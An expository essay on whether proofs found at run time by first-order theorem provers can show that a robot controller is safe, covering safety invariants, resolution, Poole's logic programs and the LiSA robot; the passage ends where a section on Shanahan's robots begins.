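# Can first-order theorem proving at run time establish that a robot controller is safe?

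## First-order logic, reactive robots and what there is to prove

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In a small line of research, that program is an automated theorem prover, which searches for a proof that one sentence follows from others. The designers write most of the sentences in advance, in a formal language called first-order logic, and the sensors supply the rest while the robot moves. The sentence to prove names the next action. *Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture* (Amir and Maynard-Reid, 1999) reports experiments in which provers for the full first-order language controlled a robot. Because such a robot acts on proofs, the question arises whether a proof found at run time, as the robot drives, can also establish that it is safe, meaning that it never drives into an obstacle.

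Engineers mostly gain confidence in robots by testing them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone give too little evidence to certify autonomous robots. They look to formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating what software must do and checking that it does it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, explain that a proof covers every possible execution of a model, not just the scenarios somebody tested, but cannot show that the model is realistic.

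### Reactive controllers and the control cycle

A reactive controller chooses each action quickly from current sensor readings and little stored state, without a long plan. Brooks (1985) described a famous early design in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. He built the controller in layers of fairly simple modules that run independently and exchange small messages, and a higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one. He demonstrated it on a detailed simulation of a robot meant to wander and map his laboratory's offices.

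The usual argument for reactive designs is speed. Jenkins's course lecture *Control Architectures* states that deliberation is slow and gets slower as complexity grows, while reaction is fast regardless. Searching for proofs looks a lot like deliberation, so a theorem prover is an odd choice for running a reactive robot.

A digital controller, reactive or not, runs in repeated control cycles. ROS's *Controller Manager*, a documentation page for the Robot Operating System, lists three operations in each cycle: read the hardware's states, update the controller, and write commands to the hardware. The engineer sets the frequency in advance. In an example from ROS's *Different update rates for Hardware Components*, one sensor runs at 1,000 hertz and the other components at 500, so a cycle of reading and writing takes one or two milliseconds. A controller that takes too long misses its update.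 A robot moving at one metre per second travels two millimetres during a two-millisecond delay and half a metre during a half-second delay. How well provers meet such deadlines has to be measured.

### Safety, liveness and invariants

Proving that a controller is safe requires a definition of "safe". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens.

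Under their formal definition, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. For example, "the robot never hits a wall" is a safety property, because once the robot has hit a wall, no later driving can make the run collision-free. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation in P. "The robot eventually reaches the door" is a liveness property, and watching the robot for a finite time cannot refute it, because the robot may still get there.

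A small change of wording can determine whether a requirement is a liveness property or a safety property. "After detecting a box, the robot eventually stops" is a liveness property, and it is no use if the box is half a metre away, because the robot could hit the box before stopping. "The robot stops within 100 milliseconds of detecting a box" is a safety property, because a violation can be detected with a clock once the 100 milliseconds have passed.

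Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two parts can be proved separately. A robot needs both, because one that never leaves its charging dock never drives into anything but never reaches a goal either. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved theorems of both kinds about their ground robot, showing that it avoids collisions and that it can still reach a goal while driving this carefully.

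They also had to decide which collisions to forbid. When obstacles are stationary, any collision is the robot's fault, so all collisions can be forbidden. That guarantee is impossible with moving obstacles, because one can always run into a parked robot. One of their theorems instead rules out collisions while the robot is moving, given a known upper limit on the speed of obstacles.

The standard way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. By induction the condition always holds, so if it rules out what the property forbids, the system is safe in that respect. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gave a formal account of this link between safety and invariance, which until then had rested on practical experience.

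The safety requirement itself seldom works as the invariant. "The distance to the wall is greater than zero" is true of a robot one centimetre from the wall and travelling at two metres per second. It will be false in a moment, whatever the controller chooses. For stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues use a stronger condition:

distance > v² / 2b

Here v is the robot's speed and b its braking deceleration, so the right-hand side is the braking distance. As long as the condition holds, the robot has room to stop. Full braking preserves it, and their model permits full braking in every cycle. Acceleration is riskier, because the robot may gain speed for a whole cycle before the controller runs again. If A is the maximum acceleration and ε the longest possible time between two control decisions, the controller may accelerate only when

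distance > v² / 2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The extra term covers the ground the robot gains during the cycle, plus the braking distance that its added speed will cost.

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, with b = 2 and A = 1 metre per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds. Its braking distance is 25 centimetres, and the test for acceleration requires a distance of about 41 centimetres. A robot 35 centimetres from a box therefore satisfies the invariant but must not accelerate. One cycle of acceleration would carry it 10.5 centimetres forward, leaving 24.5 centimetres when it would need just over 30 to stop. Mitsch and colleagues note that without the bound ε the robot would not be safe, because its control might never run.

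### Entailment and resolution: the box example

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects and relations. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives such as "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A toy controller needs only two rules and two facts:

- ∀x ∀t (Obstacle(x) ∧ Near(x, t) → Blocked(t)). Any obstacle that is near at time t blocks the path at t.
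- ∀t (Blocked(t) → Do(stop, t)). A robot with a blocked path stops.
- Obstacle(box). The box is an obstacle.
- Near(box, now). The box is near at this moment.

The rules come from the designer, and Near(box, now) might come from a sonar reading. All four are axioms, which the prover takes as true. In this control cycle it has to find out whether they entail Do(stop, now). Axioms entail a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation in which all the axioms are true; logicians write Γ ⊨ α for "the axioms Γ entail the sentence α". There are infinitely many such situations, so no program can inspect them all one at a time. A prover instead applies fixed rules of inference to the sentences themselves, and a successful chain of inferences is a proof.

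A system of inference rules is sound if the axioms entail everything it proves from them, and complete if it can prove everything they entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness higher, because an incomplete system only misses some conclusions, while an unsound one can draw false conclusions from true information. Neither property depends on whether the axioms are true. If the sonar echo came from the floor and no box is near, a sound prover will still derive Do(stop, now).

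The most popular family of proof methods uses a rule called resolution, which infers "p or r" from "p or q" and "not-q or r". Resolution proofs usually work by contradiction. The prover adds the negation of the sentence to be proved, then rewrites every sentence as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or". For example, "If Blocked(t) then Do(stop, t)" becomes "not Blocked(t), or Do(stop, t)", with the "for all" left implicit. The prover then tries to derive the empty clause, which is false because it has no alternatives. When two expressions differ only because one contains a variable, the prover substitutes a value that makes them match, which is called unification.

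| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Obstacle(x) ∨ ¬Near(x, t) ∨ Blocked(t) | rule |
| 2 | ¬Blocked(t) ∨ Do(stop, t) | rule |
| 3 | Obstacle(box) | fact |
| 4 | Near(box, now) | fact |
| 5 | ¬Do(stop, now) | negated conclusion |
| 6 | ¬Blocked(now) | from 2 and 5, with t = now |
| 7 | ¬Obstacle(x) ∨ ¬Near(x, now) | from 1 and 6, with t = now |
| 8 | ¬Near(box, now) | from 3 and 7, with x = box |
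| 9 | empty clause | from 4 and 8 |

Lines 6 to 9 are the four resolution steps of a proof by contradiction. If the robot did not stop now, its path would not be blocked now, so nothing would be both an obstacle and near. The box is an obstacle, so it would not be near. But the box is near, so the robot does stop now.

The table shows only the useful steps. A prover has to find them among valid but unnecessary ones, such as resolving line 1 with line 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy solves a similarly small problem in two ways. Brute force reaches the empty clause at line 21 after deriving one formula six times, while a strategy that always builds on the latest result reaches it at line 8. Research problems take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps.

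### When there is no proof to find

Resolution is complete for refutations. If the axioms entail the conclusion, the empty clause can be derived from the axioms and the negated conclusion in a finite number of steps, and a prover that eventually tries every possible step will find it. There is no equally strong guarantee when the conclusion does not follow.

If the sonar reports nothing, line 4 disappears. The prover can still derive line 8, ¬Near(box, now), but no clause contradicts it. With so few clauses, the prover soon runs out of new steps and can report that no proof exists.

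We now add the rule ∀x ∀t (Near(x, next(t)) → Near(x, t)), where next(t) is the control cycle after t. This is a crude way to say that obstacles do not appear suddenly. Line 8 and the new rule yield ¬Near(box, next(now)). That clause and the same rule yield ¬Near(box, next(next(now))), and so on. Every clause is new and none is empty, so the simple search never ends. A person sees the pattern at once, and a program that looks for counterexamples, situations in which the axioms are true and the conclusion false, could settle this case too.

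No program can decide every question of first-order entailment, because the problem is only semi-decidable. Some procedures can confirm every entailment that holds, but none can also detect every case where entailment fails.

So if the prover has not derived Do(stop, now) by the end of the robot's cycle, there may be no proof, or the search may have needed another millisecond. A second search, for a proof of ¬Do(stop, now), helps only if the axioms entail one of the two sentences. Without the sonar fact, the box axioms entail neither, because they do not exclude other reasons for stopping.

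A designer can restrict the prover to a decidable fragment of first-order logic, for which some procedure always finishes with an answer. The fragment can express less than the full language, and the procedure may still finish too late. The robot therefore needs a fallback for cycles in which no answer arrives in time, and someone has to show that the fallback is safe. In ROS, designers can list fallback controllers to start when a controller reports an error, but an overrun alone produces only a warning.

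### Three meanings of "proved safe"

If the prover reaches line 9 in time and the robot stops, an engineer who calls the controller "proved safe" could mean any of three things.

The entailment claim is that the axioms, including the sensor facts, entail this action. Line 9 establishes this for the box. How much this matters depends on the status of the axioms. *Logic Programming for Robot Control* proposes logic programs as a formal specification of what an agent should do, given what it senses and its earlier inputs and actions. If the axioms are read as such a specification, a proof of Do(stop, now) shows that the specification requires stopping.

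The step claim is that this action, taken from the robot's present state, preserves an invariant. In the numerical example, at 35 centimetres from the box, the claim is true of braking and false of accelerating. It depends on speed, braking power and cycle length, none of which appear in the box axioms. Suppose "near" means "within half a metre" and the robot with b = 2 approaches at two metres per second. It needs a metre to stop, so it hits the box even though every step of the refutation is valid. A designer could write braking distances into the definition of Near, or have the prover prove instead that the invariant will still hold when the next cycle begins.

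The controller claim is that, in any state that satisfies the invariant, every action the controller can choose preserves it. If the robot also starts in such a state, the safety property follows for all runs by induction. Mitsch and colleagues proved a claim of this kind with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They left A, b and ε as symbols, so the theorem holds for any values within the stated constraints. The theorem also establishes that the next cycle will offer a safe action, since braking in their model is always available and always preserves the invariant. A successful check of the current action may not establish this.

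The dispute over theorem-proving robots turns on which of these claims a proof found during a single control cycle delivers.

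## The case for deriving a robot's actions from logical axioms

Theorem provers were choosing actions for robots well before Brooks built his layered controller. Cordell Green, in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), gave a resolution prover called QA3 puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, along with some practical problems for a simple robot. His axioms described states of the world and the effects of actions on them. Here is a small example of the method, in which move(a, b, s) stands for the state that results when the robot moves from a to b in state s:

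- At(a, s₀). The robot starts at a.
- ∀s (At(a, s) → At(b, move(a, b, s))). Moving from a to b puts it at b.
- ∀s (At(b, s) → At(c, move(b, c, s))). Moving from b to c puts it at c.

To get the robot to c, the user asks for a proof of ∃s At(c, s), which means that there is a state in which the robot is at c. The prover searches for a proof by contradiction, as in the box example. It substitutes values for s during the search, and Green extended the proof procedure to record them. The recorded value here is move(b, c, move(a, b, s₀)), which can be read from the inside out as a plan to move from a to b and then from b to c.

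If the axioms are true, this plan reaches c. The robot may still hit an obstacle, because neither the axioms nor the goal mentions any. The axioms also don't entail that a box stays where it is while the robot moves. A designer has to add rules for all of the many things an action leaves unchanged. Researchers call this the frame problem.

QA3 also finished its proof before the robot moved. If somebody then pushes a box into the path, the plan is out of date and the robot needs a new proof.

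### Brooks's objection

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that this approach suited laboratories better than the real world. His main example was Shakey, a mobile robot from the late 1960s. A separate computer analysed Shakey's camera images and merged the results into a first-order model of the robot's surroundings. A program called STRIPS then used the model to plan a sequence of actions.

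Shakey and two similar robots ran "excruciatingly slowly", although they used the most powerful computers available and little around them moved. Brooks reports that perception and model-building consumed much of the processing time, while planning and acting took relatively little, so the robots' slowness is weaker evidence against theorem proving than it seems. He makes a separate argument against search, that search times grow exponentially with the size of the problem and that steadily faster computers had hidden this from researchers.

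Shakey better supports the objection about brittleness. Its rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges whose surfaces were each painted a different colour. The walls had a uniform colour and dark baseboards, so the camera could easily find where they met the floor. According to Brooks, twenty years later no mobile robot had matched all of Shakey's performance in an ordinary office. He concluded that complete models of the environment are impossible to obtain and that robots do not need them.

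A historical review from 2020, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's clarification that a robot may have representations that are partial models of the world. His objection to models therefore has much less force against a logical controller that needs only a few facts, all close to the sensor readings.

### Poole's logic programs

David Poole proposed a controller that derives a robot's actions from logical axioms in *Logic Programming for Robot Control* (1995). He was challenging what he saw as the field's assumption that logic might suit high-level planning but not low-level reactive control.

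Poole treats an agent as a function from its history of inputs to its outputs, where the output at any time can depend only on what has already happened. To specify such a function in logic, one has to exclude every case in which the output is wrong for the inputs. A rule of the form "if these inputs, then this output" does this for the inputs it names. Logicians call a rule with a single positive conclusion a definite clause, and a logic program is a collection of rules of roughly this kind.

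These programs are weaker than full first-order logic and cannot state that the robot should turn left or right without specifying which. Poole replies that a robot has to commit to one action anyway. He handles uncertainty about the world separately, with probabilities. His companion paper, *Sensing and Acting in the Independent Choice Logic* (1995), combines logic programs with choices made by agents and by nature.

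Poole's programs use negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. He also requires the rules to be acyclic, so that no conclusion depends on itself, even indirectly. Poole (1997), in *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, notes that the logic at the base of his later system entails exactly one of p and ¬p for every proposition p. Without the sonar fact, the box axioms left Do(stop, now) open. Under negation as failure they yield ¬Do(stop, now), but only because the missing sonar fact counts as false.

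A robot has to remember things, so a program can assign a value to a quantity at a particular time, and the value persists until a later assignment replaces it. If one rule sets the desired direction to 90 degrees at time 12 and another sets it to 0 at time 20, the desired direction stays at 90 until time 20, when it becomes 0. Poole made new values take effect immediately so that a robot changes what it is doing as soon as it has reason to. The designer needs no separate rule to keep the direction unchanged between assignments, which deals with the frame problem for remembered values.

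**Change over continuous time.** Other quantities, such as position, change all the time. Poole's rules calculate a new position from the last one, the velocity and the time elapsed:

x(t) = x(t₁) + v · (t − t₁)

With steps of finite length, this is an approximation whenever the velocity varies. Poole therefore defines a value as following from the axioms "in the limit" if, for every tolerance, there is a step length below which the axioms always yield an answer within that tolerance. This gives statements about continuous motion an exact meaning, but a real controller runs at some fixed rate, and a theorem about the limit is not enough to determine how fast it must run. Mitsch and colleagues' condition for acceleration can be used to work this out, because it includes the cycle length ε.

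Poole calls code that runs the axioms literally "hopelessly inefficient". To find the current desired direction, the program would have to look back for the last event that changed it. To check whether such an event happened at an earlier time, it would need the desired direction just before that time, and so on back to the start. Poole avoids this by storing the latest value of each quantity that the rules may refer to. This works because a robot receives its inputs in order, so all earlier inputs have arrived by the time it has to act. The stored values are the agent's state. In each cycle, the prover derives the output from the current inputs and the state, however long the robot has been running.

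### The maze robot

Poole illustrates the method with a robot that tries to travel east through a maze. It has a compass, a sensor that detects obstacles in front and another that detects them on the right. It can steer left, right or straight, and it has no control over its speed. Directions are in degrees anticlockwise from east, so north is 90. In words, its main rules are:

- If the robot is travelling in its previous desired direction and the way ahead is blocked, add 90 degrees to the desired direction.
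- If it is travelling in its previous desired direction, the right side is not blocked and the desired direction is not 0, subtract 90 degrees.
- If the desired direction is more than 5 degrees to the left of the compass heading, steer left. If it is more than 5 degrees to the right, steer right. Otherwise steer straight.

The only thing the robot has to remember is its desired direction. A meeting with a wall might go like this:

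| Time | Heading | Front | Right | Desired direction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | blocked | clear | 0° becomes 90° | left |
| 1 | 10° | blocked | clear | 90° persists | left |
| 9 | 90° | clear | blocked | 90° persists | straight |
| 20 | 90° | clear | clear | 90° becomes 0° | right |

At time 1 the front sensor still detects the wall, but the first rule does not apply, because the robot is no longer travelling in its desired direction. Poole included that condition so the designer would not have to consider sensor readings mid-turn. After four more left turns than right turns, the desired direction is 360, which is also east. Since 360 is not 0, the second rule still makes the robot turn right when it can and follow the wall. This gets it out of dead ends that would trap a robot that simply resumed its course.

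The same rules can run in two modes. In what Poole calls situated mode, the rules take readings from real sensors and send commands to real motors. In simulation mode, the readings come from further axioms that describe the maze and the robot's motion. These axioms set the speed at 1 unit of distance per unit of time and the turning rate at 10 degrees per unit of time. The simulation of the robot and maze ran at more than 20 steps per second on a 68040, a desktop processor of the period. Poole reported only a simulation and described the work as a proposal and an initial feasibility study.

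### One text for specification and program

Usually an engineer writes down what a robot should do and a programmer then writes code to make it do so. If the code departs from the specification, a proof about the specification may not hold for the robot. In logical control, the specification is also the program. Poole's rules serve as both, and Shanahan, in *High-Level Robot Control Through Logic*, likewise describes a robot's program as a collection of logical formulae. Poole contrasts his approach with GOLOG, a robot language whose programs look like conventional code and are not themselves sentences in a logic.

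Deriving actions from axioms is attractive for safety because the robot runs the same rules that a designer proves theorems about. Poole describes his maze and his robot in the same language, so a designer could even try to prove, from both sets of axioms, that the robot never reaches a wall.

This depends on the machinery that executes the rules. Poole's system replaces the definition of "last assigned value" with a lookup in memory, so it does not run his axioms as written. An engineer could verify this small translation step once for all programs. Poole also suggests compiling the rules into circuits, as other researchers had done with logical designs, but that would be a larger step.

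A more serious difficulty is that the rules may specify the wrong behaviour. Poole's rules cover steering but not collisions. The robot turns 10 degrees for each unit it travels, so a full circle is 36 units long and has a radius of about 5.7 units. The robot therefore gets about 5.7 units closer to a wall while it turns to run alongside it. If the front sensor detects walls only 4 units ahead, the robot correctly derives "steer left" at every step and still hits the wall. Removing the gap between specification and code doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the specification. To find it, somebody has to state the safety property separately and compare it with the rules, the sensor's range and the robot's turning circle.

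### Adding a rule while the robot runs

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, introduced the term "elaboration tolerance" for a virtue of logical descriptions. *Elaboration Tolerance* (1998) defines a formalism as elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify a set of facts expressed in it to account for new phenomena or changed circumstances. The simplest modification is to add a sentence.

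Suppose a robot that derives its actions from axioms keeps driving at glass doors. Its operator can add ∀x (GlassDoor(x) → Obstacle(x)), and from the next cycle every rule about obstacles also applies to glass doors. Nobody has to find each place in a program that tests for obstacles, or take the robot out of service to install a new version. This could shorten the time between discovering a hazard and removing it, if the robot can recognise a glass door.

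In first-order logic, adding an axiom never cancels an old conclusion. If the axioms entail Do(go, now) and a designer adds a rule that makes them entail Do(stop, now), they entail both, and the robot's behaviour may depend on which proof the prover finds first. Adding an axiom that the robot never does both would make the axioms contradictory, and contradictory axioms entail every sentence, including Do(accelerate, now).

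Negation as failure avoids this problem. If the original rule permits driving only when the program cannot prove that the path is blocked, a new way of proving Blocked withdraws the permission. But a new rule can also withdraw a command to stop, if the designer made that command depend on the absence of some exception. Poole does not expect users of his language to be able to "just throw any knowledge in", because missing rules have a particular meaning and users must express ignorance in specific ways.

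An operator can also add a true and useful fact too late for the robot to avoid a collision. The earlier robot is 35 centimetres from a box and needs 25 centimetres to stop. Suppose an operator now adds the fact that the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only half their usual deceleration. The braking distance becomes 50 centimetres, so the invariant is already false and no command can restore it in time. A safe update needs a check that the new invariant holds at the moment of the change, and a proof that the new rules preserve it.

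### A proof for every action

When the maze robot turns left at time 0, a person can see why. The compass read 0, the previous desired direction was 0 and the front sensor was on, so the desired direction became 90, which is more than 5 degrees to the left. Brooks acknowledges that it can be hard to identify the event or component that caused an action in his own kind of robot, because its behaviour emerges from interactions among its parts and with the world.

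A record of the proof behind each action would be valuable after an accident. If a robot stopped in front of an empty doorway, an investigator could trace the proof back to Near(box, now) and then look for a fault in the sonar. The proofs are less obviously useful beforehand. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second produces 72,000 proofs an hour, too many for people to approve each one. A small program could check each proof before the motors receive the command. This would catch bugs in the prover, which is useful because provers are complicated and proof checkers can be simple. It would not catch a false axiom or a valid proof of a dangerous command.

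Negation as failure also makes the record less informative than it looks. The controller may conclude that the path is clear only because it failed to prove that the path is blocked. If the sensor missed a box, the derivation will contain no false sensor reading. A fact about the box will be missing instead, and the investigator can't notice that without other evidence that the box was there.

### Rules for objects nobody listed

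The rule about obstacles in the box example begins with "for all x", so it applies to a second box, a chair or a visitor's suitcase as soon as the axioms describe one. The designer does not need to know how many obstacles there will be or what they will be named. This is perhaps the most attractive of the four arguments for a robot that works among people, because a safety requirement usually concerns all obstacles, and a list drawn up in advance will leave some out.

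Nilsson (2001), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, offers a good test of it. He describes a system with a hand that stacks blocks on a table. Its sensors report which block is on which and what the hand is holding, and a rule with variables works out which blocks are clear:

¬∃x On(x, y) ∧ ¬Holding(y) → Clear(y)

A block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. When somebody puts a new block E on block B, the sensors add On(E, B), and the part of the program that updates conclusions deletes Clear(B) without anyone having to write a rule about E.

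If the sensors miss E, however, the system still derives that B is clear, because Nilsson assumes negation as failure, which treats "there is no record of anything on B" as "nothing is on B". The hand may then pick up B with E on top. The rule covers objects that the designer did not name only if the sensors detect them.

Giving up negation as failure does not solve the problem on its own. To derive Clear(B), the prover would then need an axiom such as ∀x ¬On(x, B), which covers every object and does not follow from any list of detected objects. Without that axiom, the hand would never pick up the block. A more cautious designer could make Clear(B) depend on positive evidence, such as an unobstructed camera view showing that the top of B is bare. Similarly, the designer could let a mobile robot drive only where a recent range reading shows free floor. The robot would then stop when a reading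 is missing, but a false reading of free floor would still send it into the obstacle.

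## Mobile robots that were controlled by theorem provers

Poole tested his maze robot only in simulation. Other researchers put logical reasoning on real robots in the 1990s, but most used it to choose destinations and schedules while ordinary software kept the robot away from obstacles. Eyal Amir and Pedrito Maynard-Reid used theorem provers for both planning and obstacle avoidance on their robot, LiSA. It is therefore the closest thing to a practical test of whether run-time proof can stop a robot from hitting things.

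### Brooks's levels of competence

LiSA takes its structure from Brooks's subsumption architecture, a layered controller that divides a robot's abilities into eight levels of competence. At the lowest level, the robot avoids contact with objects. At the second it wanders without hitting things, and at the third it explores. At the fourth it uses a map to plan routes, and at the highest levels it plans changes to the world and reasons about how objects behave.

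Each level has its own layer of control, so an engineer can get obstacle avoidance working before adding a layer for wandering. The lower layers keep running even when a higher one suppresses their outputs. Brooks used this system to control a real robot as it wandered around a laboratory.

Putting obstacle avoidance in the bottom layer does not guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles. If a higher layer replaces the bottom layer's "halt" with "forward", the robot keeps moving. To rule this out, an engineer would have to examine every connection through which a higher layer can suppress a command to stop.

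### A theorem prover in every layer

Amir and Maynard-Reid kept the layers but changed what was in them. They wrote a separate set of first-order axioms for each layer and used independent theorem provers to derive each layer's outputs from its inputs. (A longer version of their paper appeared in 2004, when Maynard-Reid was publishing as Maynard-Zhang.)

Amir described the robot LiSA in a written panel discussion, Shapiro, Amir and colleagues' *Commonsense and Embodied Agents* (2001). LiSA ran on a Nomad 200, a commercial wheeled robot, and had to avoid obstacles and find its way around an office. Its software had five layers that ran in parallel and exchanged axioms over TCP/IP. Sensor data also arrived as axioms. In a simulation of the building, LiSA could use the lifts to travel between offices, but the real robot did not do this.

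Splitting the reasoning this way partly answers a common complaint about logical robots. In *Tagged Behavior-Based Systems*, Horswill objects that classical artificial intelligence keeps all knowledge in one central database, whereas a robot is a distributed system whose sensing, reasoning and motor processes run in parallel, often on separate processors. LiSA had no central database, and each prover worked with its own layer's axioms. This also limited the damage from contradictions. If two layers' axioms contradict each other, neither prover can derive an arbitrary command from the contradiction until one layer sends its axiom to the other. Amir noted that the layers' views of the world might be inconsistent and left open whether designers should worry about it.

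All five layers used the same prover, the Prolog Technology Theorem Prover (PTTP). Prolog, a programming language that runs logic programs much like Poole's, is fast partly because it takes shortcuts. It can search one unpromising line forever and miss a short proof elsewhere, and it usually omits a check that unification needs to be sound. Mark Stickel developed PTTP in the 1980s to remove these defects and extend Prolog's method to full first-order logic. PTTP looks for every proof up to a maximum depth and, if it finds none, starts again with a greater depth. If no proof exists, it may keep increasing the depth indefinitely, so a robot needs a way to interrupt it.

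Amir wanted a prover that was simple and easy to modify. He mentions features such as semantic attachments, which connect symbols in the axioms to ordinary code. A prover can use one to do arithmetic, for example, instead of deriving the answer from axioms about numbers. The reliability of the proof then depends on the attached code.

### Circumscription and the missing objects

Amir mentions that LiSA had a potential field, a standard navigation technique in which each obstacle exerts an imaginary push that gets stronger as the robot gets closer. The program adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction.

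Adding up the objects' pushes requires a complete list of objects, which sensors do not supply. Suppose the axioms are Object(A) and Object(B). These axioms are also true if there is a third object, whose push would change the total, so they do not entail any particular direction of travel.

Amir and Maynard-Reid filled such gaps with circumscription, a method of default reasoning due to McCarthy. To circumscribe a predicate is to consider only those situations in which the axioms are true and the predicate applies to as few things as they allow. If A(P) stands for the axioms about a predicate P, the definition is:

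CIRC[A; P] = A(P) ∧ ¬∃p (A(p) ∧ p ⊂ P)

Here p ⊂ P means that P applies to everything p applies to and to something else besides. The second half of the formula therefore excludes any P that could be made smaller without making the axioms false. Circumscribing Object in the example gives:

∀x (Object(x) ↔ x = A ∨ x = B)

The program can now add up two pushes and choose a direction. If a higher layer then sends the axiom Object(C), circumscription gives a list of three objects instead. The conclusion that A and B are the only objects no longer follows, although nobody deleted an axiom. LiSA's higher layers override its lower ones this way, by sending down conclusions that make the lower layer withdraw an assumption, whereas a higher layer in Brooks's design replaces an output.

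Amir's own statement of LiSA's default is that all the objects in the world are "those whose existence I can prove". This sounds like negation as failure, and the two often give the same answer, but they differ when the axioms contain an "or". Suppose a sonar echo might have come from either side of the robot:

Blocked(left) ∨ Blocked(right)

The program can prove neither that the left is blocked nor that the right is blocked. Simple negation as failure would therefore treat both sides as clear, which contradicts the axiom. Circumscribing Blocked leaves two possibilities, that only the left is blocked or that only the right is, so the robot cannot conclude that it is safe to turn either way.

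Even here, circumscription is optimistic, because it entails that one of the two sides is clear when there might be a box on each. It assumes as few obstacles as the evidence permits, which is a strange policy for a robot that must avoid them. A designer who wants the robot to rely on positive evidence could circumscribe Clear instead of Blocked, so that a direction counts as clear only if the axioms require it.

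Circumscription also creates a practical problem for a first-order prover, because its definition quantifies over predicates ("there is no predicate p such that…") and first-order logic can quantify only over objects. A designer has to find an equivalent first-order sentence, like the one about A and B above. Shanahan reports in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation* that this is usually straightforward for his robot's axioms, because circumscribing them amounts to replacing "if" with "if and only if".

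### From a sonar reading to a motor command

Each of LiSA's layers has some axioms that never change. One of Amir's examples is that the result of moving to a place is that the robot is in that place. The layer updates everything else in every cycle. For the lowest layer, which chooses the robot's movements, a cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The sensors supply new facts, such as the robot's current position or an object that the sonar has detected.
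2. Higher layers may send further facts. Amir's example is an object five metres to the left.
3. The defaults add the assumption that there are no other objects.
4. The prover searches for a proof of ∃X ∃Y move(X, Y), which means that there is some movement to make.
5. If it finds one, it returns the values it substituted for X and Y, as Green's QA3 did for plans. Amir's sample answer is move(217, 400), and the software turns this into a command to the motors.

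The prover in a higher layer handles other questions. For example, it might prove that an extra object exists and send that conclusion down to influence where the robot goes. The lowest layer still derives the movement, using all of its own axioms about obstacles. This looks safer than letting a higher layer replace "halt" with "forward".

But a message can have much the same effect, even if it is false. Amir says that if somebody tells LiSA there is always an object very close behind it, the robot becomes "brave" and moves faster in whichever direction it is going.

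In a simplified version with invented numbers, each object pushes the robot with a strength of 1/d, where d is its distance in metres from the robot's centre, and the robot's speed is proportional to the total push. An imaginary object that stays half a metre behind the robot pushes it towards a wall with a strength of 2. The wall's opposing push grows as the robot approaches and reaches 2 at half a metre, so the robot stops there. If somebody moves the imaginary object to 20 centimetres behind the robot, the forward push rises to 5 and the pushes balance 20 centimetres from the wall, so a robot with a radius of 25 centimetres hits the wall before reaching that point.

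Proving that such a robot is safe would require showing either that the lowest layer keeps enough braking distance whatever messages it receives, or that there is a limit on what the other layers and the operator can send. Amir acknowledges that flawed information can cause flawed behaviour. His example is a robot that enters a tight spot and gets stuck at a local minimum of the potential field, where the pushes cancel. This is a failure of liveness, since the robot stops making progress but does not hit the wall.

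Amir says that designers have to limit the time for each reasoning task and decide what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time. He suggests "stay put", "continue what you are doing", or ignoring or discounting the last message from the layer that failed to answer. Stopping is safer than continuing, provided the robot still has room to brake, because a robot that continues is following a decision that its prover derived before the latest sonar reading.

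Adding axioms can make the prover fail to return an answer more often. In LiSA, an operator can add facts while the robot is moving but cannot change the prover's search strategy in the same way. Amir warns that new information may therefore throw the search "off track" and make it spend a long time on fruitless possibilities. An operator who correctly reports a hazard could thus delay the robot's response to it.

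Amir says that unreliable sonars may also require extra reasoning cycles to compare a reading with those of neighbouring sonars or with the robot's previous state. These comparisons make a false reading less likely to send the robot the wrong way, but the robot keeps moving while the prover carries them out.

### What the LiSA experiments support

LiSA's safety depended on proofs it found while driving, because it used its provers to avoid collisions. Amir lists obstacle avoidance among the robot's tasks, and all of the layers used PTTP.

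Amir and Maynard-Reid conclude from their experiments that it is feasible to control a robot with provers for full first-order logic. They also claim several benefits for the design: it serves multiple goals at once and reactively, allows high-level tasks, tolerates changes to its knowledge at run time, and lets designers give a robot more commonsense knowledge. They do not list a guarantee against collisions. Feasibility is still a significant result, given how slow Shakey was, but it does not rule out occasional collisions.

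Amir says he developed his logical theories "as an engineer", by building a prototype, testing it, correcting it and testing it again. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in axioms, but it means that confidence in LiSA's axioms rested on tests, as it does for any other robot software.

The logic had a formal semantics that defined exactly what the layers' axioms meant together, and a designer could start from it to prove an invariant. According to Amir, however, the program also kept some beliefs over time, such as which room the robot had been in earlier, and the semantics did not account for changes to them. A proof based on the semantics alone would therefore have left out part of the running program.

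### Shanahan's robots and explanation by abduction

Murray Shanahan used logic to work out what was around a Rug Warrior, one of the simplest and cheapest mobile robots on the market. The robot had three bump switches around its edge, and the two at the front could together distinguish three directions of collision. The robot was supposed to build a map from these signals.

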